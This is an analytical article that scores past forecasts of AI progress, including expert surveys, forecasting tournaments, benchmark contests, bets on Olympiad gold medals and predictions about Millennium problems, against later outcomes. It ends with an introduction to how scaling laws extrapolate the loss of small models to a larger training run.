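1. **Fitting a curve to each person's answers.** Every respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues turn these into a smooth curve called a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through all three points.
2. **Combining the curves.** For each year, they take the mean of the probabilities on all the individual curves. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

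The first step can badly distort a person's answers, as the earlier example showed. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast barely changed.

The second step matters much more. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% for the same year. The mean is 28% and the median is 5%. In the early years, a few people with high probabilities pull the mean above the median. Later, a few people who still give very low probabilities hold the mean down, and for occupations it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

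Adamczewski prefers the median and treats tasks and occupations as a single question, which gives a probability of 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and the respondents disagreed so much that no single curve represents them well. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. This pattern would be less likely if expertise were driving the answers.

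The dates therefore deserve little weight. The change between 2022 and 2023 is more informative because the wording stayed the same, and Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion. Even the version of the question that produced later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than both versions combined in 2022 (37 years). This suggests a real change in researchers' expectations, which was larger than the change over the previous six years.

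### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group released the MATH benchmark, wanted forecasts he could check within a year. In August 2021 he commissioned them through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes.

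| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters also gave full probability distributions. On the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, the outcome was far out in the upper tail. On the other two, it was near the edge but within the range forecasters had considered possible. The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%, and the gain from there, measured in log-odds, was about 3.9 times as large as forecast.

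Google published the MATH score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question resolved. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

But an earlier deadline would only have postponed the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

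Hypermind's software may partly explain the errors, because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had no recorded forecasts from AI researchers to compare with these. He suspected that the typical researcher would have done even worse, partly because he himself had found the contest's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high. So, after an hour's discussion with his research group in July 2022, he published his own forecasts for June 2023.

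This time the outcomes were close to the middle of Steinhardt's distributions. The best eligible MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, or slightly better by Steinhardt's assessment. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

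A calibrated forecaster would expect two results near the middle, but many poorly calibrated forecasters would also get them by luck. The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules. The researchers who scored 69.6% had another method that added about ten points, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the result would have been above Steinhardt's median instead of below it.

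According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin. Steinhardt based his first-year impression of them on informal conversations. In the second year he looked at recorded forecasts, his own and those of experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament. These experts were not the people he had talked to the year before, and they had a reason to be careful. The tournament's questions concerned 2024, so in 2023 he could only compare its forecasts with the Metaculus forecasts at the time. Comparing the two years does suggest that researchers forecast better when they write down a probability than when they talk informally.

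Insiders can have an advantage in forecasting. One participant entered both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament, but stayed out of the MMLU questions after learning the score of GPT-4, which set the record in 2023, many months before the public did.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Steinhardt's questions were all about benchmarks. In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned a broader set of 111 questions from Metaculus. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved clearly by June 2023.

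Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, with outcomes spread evenly over the forecast distributions. But this was only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best chips.
- They overestimated the number of new papers in particular areas of machine learning.
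- They slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but by little enough that it could be chance.

Prieto doubts that the questions can support the conclusion that AI improved faster on tests than in its effects on the world. Some questions about computing power used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI models. The number of papers over six months may reflect conference deadlines more than research. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasts of economic measures later erred in the other direction, as respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025.

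The crowd's accuracy in this tournament was modest. Metaculus gives forecasts on numerical questions a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the possible range gets 0. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all the site's resolved numerical questions, and about 30% of its forecasts scored no better than an even spread. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be far too optimistic, with outcomes falling below the 10th percentile of its forecasts more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

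Scores were no better on questions that resolved sooner or had more forecasters, although every question had at least 25. A smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, with leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on numerical questions. This might reflect better forecasters, but only 11 such questions had resolved, and they may have been easier.

The same site's long-range forecasts swung widely. Alexander describes a question that asked when a general AI would be able to, among other things, pass a college entrance exam and play video games. The crowd's predicted date fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a model that mainly confirmed earlier findings about the benefits of scale. These dates are so far apart that at least some must be far off, whenever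 such a system arrives.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The surveys recorded the views of researchers, while the Metaculus tournament recorded those of a crowd. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together to answer the same questions.

The tournament's own publications give different counts of participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a post Williams wrote jointly with the institute lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count is almost certainly right, because the same post reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

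The superforecasters had earned the title in a 2015 study or in later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The institute found its experts by advertising and approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts are not a representative sample of their fields and probably over-represent people who worry about catastrophes.

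*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and then joined mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded written arguments that helped others forecast better.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those concerned what AI models could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. The last column of the table divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

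| | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the experts were closer each time. If the questions were independent, someone who started with even odds could multiply the ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts had the better view of AI. But anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all four. If the correlation between the questions is 0.5, they count as about 1.6 independent questions, and the odds fall to roughly 5 to 1.

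Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, only just above the 50.3% that Minerva had reached by the end of June 2022. The experts' forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant cited the failure of the 2021 forecasts as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

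The climate questions suggest that the experts' lead on AI could also come partly from general optimism about technology. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

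The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. All the groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

Individual participants did not beat either of the two simple baselines, which were assuming no change and extrapolating the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

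Accuracy on near-term questions has so far not shown whose views on long-term risks to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that discussion over four months didn't change either group's views much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The participants most concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also describes much closer agreement on near-term AI progress than on AI risk. When people with opposite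 views of the long term make similar short-term forecasts, short-term results can't do much to show who is right about the long term.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

People outside the tournament also made numerical forecasts about the Olympiad. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was arguing about the pace of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon. Christiano described the resulting bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

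Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They dropped an existing challenge's requirement that the AI be open source, because that requirement could have made the question resolve as "no" even if an AI was able to win gold. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year, as identified in advance by a rule.

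The table puts their forecasts beside the others on record from 2022. Lower logarithmic scores are better.

| Forecaster | Probability | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, a play-money prediction market | 40% | 0.9 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.8 |
| Tournament's domain experts | 8.6% | 2.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.5 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2.3% | 3.8 |

The market's forecast was the most accurate, but its price was not very informative at that stage, because one trader had just pushed it down from 58% to 40% and thought 40% was still too high. Yudkowsky made a quick guess, while Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds before making his forecast. The superforecasters gave the lowest probability, even though they had the most time and information and could revise their forecasts until October 2022, months after Minerva's result on MATH.

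The outcome was still uncertain a year before the event. In 2024 a specialised Google system, AlphaProof, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, and the market rose to about 69%. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written shortly before the 2025 contest, noted that the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems on a similar US contest. Another bet, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, was also correct, but the size of a bet doesn't reveal the bettor's probability.

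When the gold medals came in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved "yes". He had agreed in advance that this would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A "no" would have earned Christiano only about an eighth of a bit. Several readers thought doubling was too much for a question neither man had spent much effort on, and Christiano largely agreed.

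Google's model solved five of the six problems, so the medal alone doesn't show whether it solved the hardest one, the subject of his 4% forecast. He had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, or by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

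## Scoring the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were far more accurate than those for 2022. The forecasts for 2026 look worse, because scores rose faster than most people expected and AI solved mathematical problems that most forecasters had thought it wouldn't solve for a decade or more.

### The AI Digest survey

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's questions about 2025 expected fast progress. Half thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 had put that date at 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Of the respondents with experience in AI, 80% had five years or less.

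Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

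The last column is the pace multiplier, which is calculated from log-odds, or from raw scores for RE-Bench. Where a test has two starting scores, the calculation uses o3's. The forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for OSWorld and Cybench, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The geometric mean of the five multipliers is about 1.07, so overall progress on the five tests was slightly faster than the median forecast.

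A few dozen respondents explained their answers. Many wrote that Cybench looked hard, but they did not extrapolate the existing trend in its scores. For SWE-bench Verified, some argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and found it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%. It doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI later audited the test and found faults in about a sixth of it, which makes that explanation more plausible.

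Respondents who expected machines to do every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue grew about 1.5 times as fast as forecast when measured in doublings, or about 1.3 times with the corrected starting figure.

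Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two clearly meant total revenue for the year, which would be much lower. Confusion between the two is a possible explanation for the forecasting error, but these responses give it little support. Respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

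### *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than the survey's respondents did, and actual progress was slower than the scenario on most measures. In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July it raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

The overall figure combines very different results:

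- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a sixth of the predicted gain in log-odds.
- **Time horizons.** METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it had published, which contained an error.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
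- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025. The scenario had companies reaching that value in June.
- **Computing power.** Growth was mostly on pace, except possibly in the size of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that nobody had run a substantially larger one than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was very unsure.

The scenario also described events in words, and its authors judged most of these descriptions to be on pace. For example, it said AI agents would be advertised as personal assistants in mid-2025 but would struggle to find many users. This seems right, although verbal predictions leave authors a lot of room to grade themselves generously.

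By 2026 the scenario's revenue prediction was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

Todd describes *AI 2027* as a modal forecast, meaning that it follows the course of events its authors thought most likely. The 65% therefore doesn't measure the size of their forecasting error, because the most likely date for a breakthrough can be much earlier than the median date. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and a scenario set in 2027 has an 85% chance of being too early.

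The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group's model moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But in February 2026 the median for fully automated coding alone was 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, and the early 2030s for Lifland. If they were well calibrated, progress should have been slower than in the scenario, and it was. The grading is therefore useful for adjusting the scenario's dates, but it is weak evidence about how well its authors forecast.

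### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in the AI Digest survey. She published a new set of forecasts in January 2026.

Several of her forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low within months. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes, and by early March she considered it clearly too conservative. She expected a FrontierMath score of about 80%, which models had passed by September. Her median for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion.

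She also listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She gave it about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier tasks and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) contains her assessment as of 13 August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
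| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

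Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. It is less clear whether AI met the journal paper milestone. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that agents could not explain their results well enough to write such a paper unaided. She counts the milestone as achieved in spirit.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes over the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at an even rate. There were four, which roughly fits her conclusion, but these include two doubtful cases, the visual novel and the journal paper, and her conclusion depends on counting them. She also graded her own forecasts, with a lot of help from two AI models, which graded the birthday party differently.

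As she points out, tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI than most. The wedding is the best counterexample on her list because it requires months of reliable work with other people, and AI was far from being able to do it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The survey's respondents and Cotra follow AI closely. Testing whether this makes their forecasts more accurate requires other groups to answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting such answers since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute sends the same people five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years.

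*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia, so the experts were mostly outsiders.

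For most numerical questions, panel members give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They are paid to take part and can win prizes based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 minutes for superforecasters and 29 for the public.

People who accept an invitation to join the panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement closely connected with AI safety, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, the main results hardly changed.

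Most of the questions have detailed resolution rules, but some depend on opinion. One asked which of three scenarios panel members would choose in 2030 as the best match for AI progress. On average, experts gave the "rapid" scenario 23%. That figure is a forecast of what panel members will say, not the probability that everything in the scenario will happen. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics objected to this framing.

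In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath's three lower tiers. The institute told them the best score so far was 19%.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Best score | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 | |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. The result for 2025 was just inside the typical expert's range, which had a 75th percentile of 41%. But the score Todd gives for September 2026 is already higher than the typical expert's 75th percentile of 93% for 2030.

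Part of that rise may come from Epoch AI's correction of 42% of the problems in June 2026, because a model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. Even if every faulty problem was impossible to score on before the correction, a model that now gets 94% would have got at least 52% on the old version. That would still be close to the experts' forecast for the end of 2027, more than a year early.

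In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute counts this score towards the question, so the forecast for 2026 will be at least 19 points too low.

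A reader of that report pointed out that the score came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2026 looks too low even at the bottom of that range, but it is much less certain that AI reached the level forecast for 2030 five years early.

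Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% reliability, for the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

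On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, about nine-tenths of the growth that experts expected by December had appeared within three weeks. The forecasts will be scored against the best result by 31 December 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 207 days after May, as in METR's long-run trend, it would be nearly 7 hours by then, twice the experts' median forecast.

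### How far Todd's comparison holds up

Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared many of these forecasts with results up to October 2026. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress, with superforecasters and the public underestimating it most. LEAP's publications support the first conclusion for all three capability questions, but some details need correcting.

He gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, while the institute gives 33%. The institute's figure is the better one to use because the institute will resolve the question. He also says that his FrontierMath forecast of 32%, which he describes as more optimistic than most, was for the end of 2026. But LEAP asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the forecast was probably for 2025, and it was one point above the expert median for that year. If so, he missed by about 9 points instead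 of more than 60.

Todd also says forecasters underestimated the use of AI at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. However, they may have overestimated how fast use would grow. The institute had given panel members a starting value of 2%, so they expected the share to double. A later version of the underlying study raised that starting value to about 4.1%, so if the figures are comparable, the share rose by only about 40%.

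The evidence that superforecasters did worst is also mixed. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall. But their median forecast for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, a figure the two companies had passed by July.

Todd's record helps test whether specialists do better. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026, closer than the expert median but still too low. He predicted 6 hours for METR's 80% horizon, which looks more realistic than the panel's 3 to 3.5. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. Like nearly everyone, he was far off on mathematics.

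### Open problems in mathematics

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Their median estimate, according to Todd, was about 2054.

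LEAP asked a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, shortly after the first Olympiad gold medals. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially assisting in solving one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Interpolating linearly between the last two figures gives a 50% chance by about 2037, about 17 years before the researchers' date. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because assisting with a proof is easier than producing one alone.

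In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), panel members with high forecasts often cited the Olympiad results and a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that its team was close to solving one of the problems. They also noted that proofs can be checked, which makes mathematics easier to train on.

Those with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought that language models could only recombine existing ideas. Others relied on the historical rate of one solution in 25 years, or noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Anyone who gave a low probability because of this wait was partly forecasting the institute's procedures. But a proof published in 2027 could still receive an award by 2030, so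 the wait can't explain much of the low forecast for 2030.

The first proof came a year later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented one by an internal model, together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. The model proved that a smooth flow can in finite time develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth.

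The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI set the model to work on all six that remained. It ran as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." He gave no probability and was speaking after the event, but his remark suggests that even people with access to the model had low expectations a week before the announcement.

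The proof also led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from both companies, and that OpenAI had started only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute does not affect how the forecasts are scored, because both sides used AI heavily.

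A second Millennium problem was solved on 20 November, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and is often called the most famous problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

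The table scores the LEAP forecasts for 2027, counting the computer-checked proofs as solutions. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Probability by 2027 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic tenth of experts | 44.5% or more | 0.8 or less |
| Median expert | 10% | 2.3 |
| Todd | 7% | 2.7 |
| Least optimistic quarter of experts | 3% or less | 3.5 or more |

This is a single question, but the forecast covered more than two years, and AI solved two of the problems within about 14 months. The 2024 researchers did much worse. Their median forecast implied a wait of about 30 years, but the first proof came in less than two years. Few people predicted anything close to this. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

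### Did following AI closely help?

The best direct comparison is the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, because both AI Digest and LEAP asked about it. The median forecast was 40% among AI Digest's respondents, 31% among LEAP's experts and 27% among the public, and the actual score was 40.7%. The AI Digest group came closest even though it answered at least five months before the LEAP panel.

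But AI Digest's survey may have had a better starting figure. AI Digest updated it to include the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3, whereas LEAP used the 19% from Epoch AI's own testing. If LEAP's experts had started from 24% and expected the same gain in log-odds, their median would have been about 38%. That would suggest that most of the difference comes from the starting figure, and only a little from better judgement about the pace of progress.

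Forecasting is easier over a short time span. The results so far imply that FrontierMath scores rose about 1.7 times as fast as LEAP's experts expected for the end of 2025, about 5 times as fast as they expected for 2027, and at least 7 times as fast as they expected for 2030. The last two ratios are rough because they depend on the corrected benchmark and on a score close to the maximum, but the gap clearly grows with the time span. The experts predicted fairly rapid gains for the next few months and then a marked slowdown, which did not happen. AI Digest's questions all covered about a year, so its respondents never had to predict whether the trend would last.

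Forecasting only a short period ahead does not guarantee accuracy. LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro covered about a year and proved wrong within weeks. AI Digest's respondents were off by almost a factor of two on revenue over a single year. The respondents did best on tests where they had a recent score to start from and could reasonably expect the recent trend to continue.

No such trend existed for the Millennium problems, and forecasters' closeness to the field made little difference to their predictions. Computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and the public all gave broadly similar probabilities. Todd, who had written at length about the pace of AI progress, gave a slightly lower probability than the median expert. Cotra did better on mathematics, giving an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem, but she was forecasting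 less than a year ahead, and AI had already solved the other five problems in the previous contest.

Todd's and Cotra's results also come from people who chose to publish their own scores, and specialists who did badly may be less likely to do so. LEAP avoids this problem because it records everyone's answers in advance. Its question about when a model will first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability should separate the groups clearly, because the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If METR's long-run trend continues from the May result, a model will first do this in early 2027.

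## Checking developers' predictions from smaller models

The forecasters scored so far mostly worked from published results. A developer planning a large training run can also train a series of small models in the same way, measure how they improve with size, and extrapolate to the large one. This method predicts some quantities very well, but it is less accurate for the abilities that most forecasting questions are about.

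### How the method works

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average logarithmic score of those predictions. Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, which they count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). A scaling law is a formula fitted to this relationship, such as

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute and L is the loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is not perfectly predictable.

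The forecast takes four steps:

1. Train several small models with the method and the kind of data planned for the large one.
2. Measure each model's loss on text that was not in its training data.
3. Find the values of a, b and c that fit the results best.
4. Put the planned compute into the formula, record the prediction, and compare it with the result of the large run.

Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64. If the constant c is 1, the rest of the loss is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64, so it falls by a fifth at each step. A run with 10,000 times the compute of the third is four steps beyond it, so its predicted loss is 1 + 0.64 × 0.8⁴, or 1.26. A simple power law without c, fitted to the first and third runs, would have predicted 1.10.

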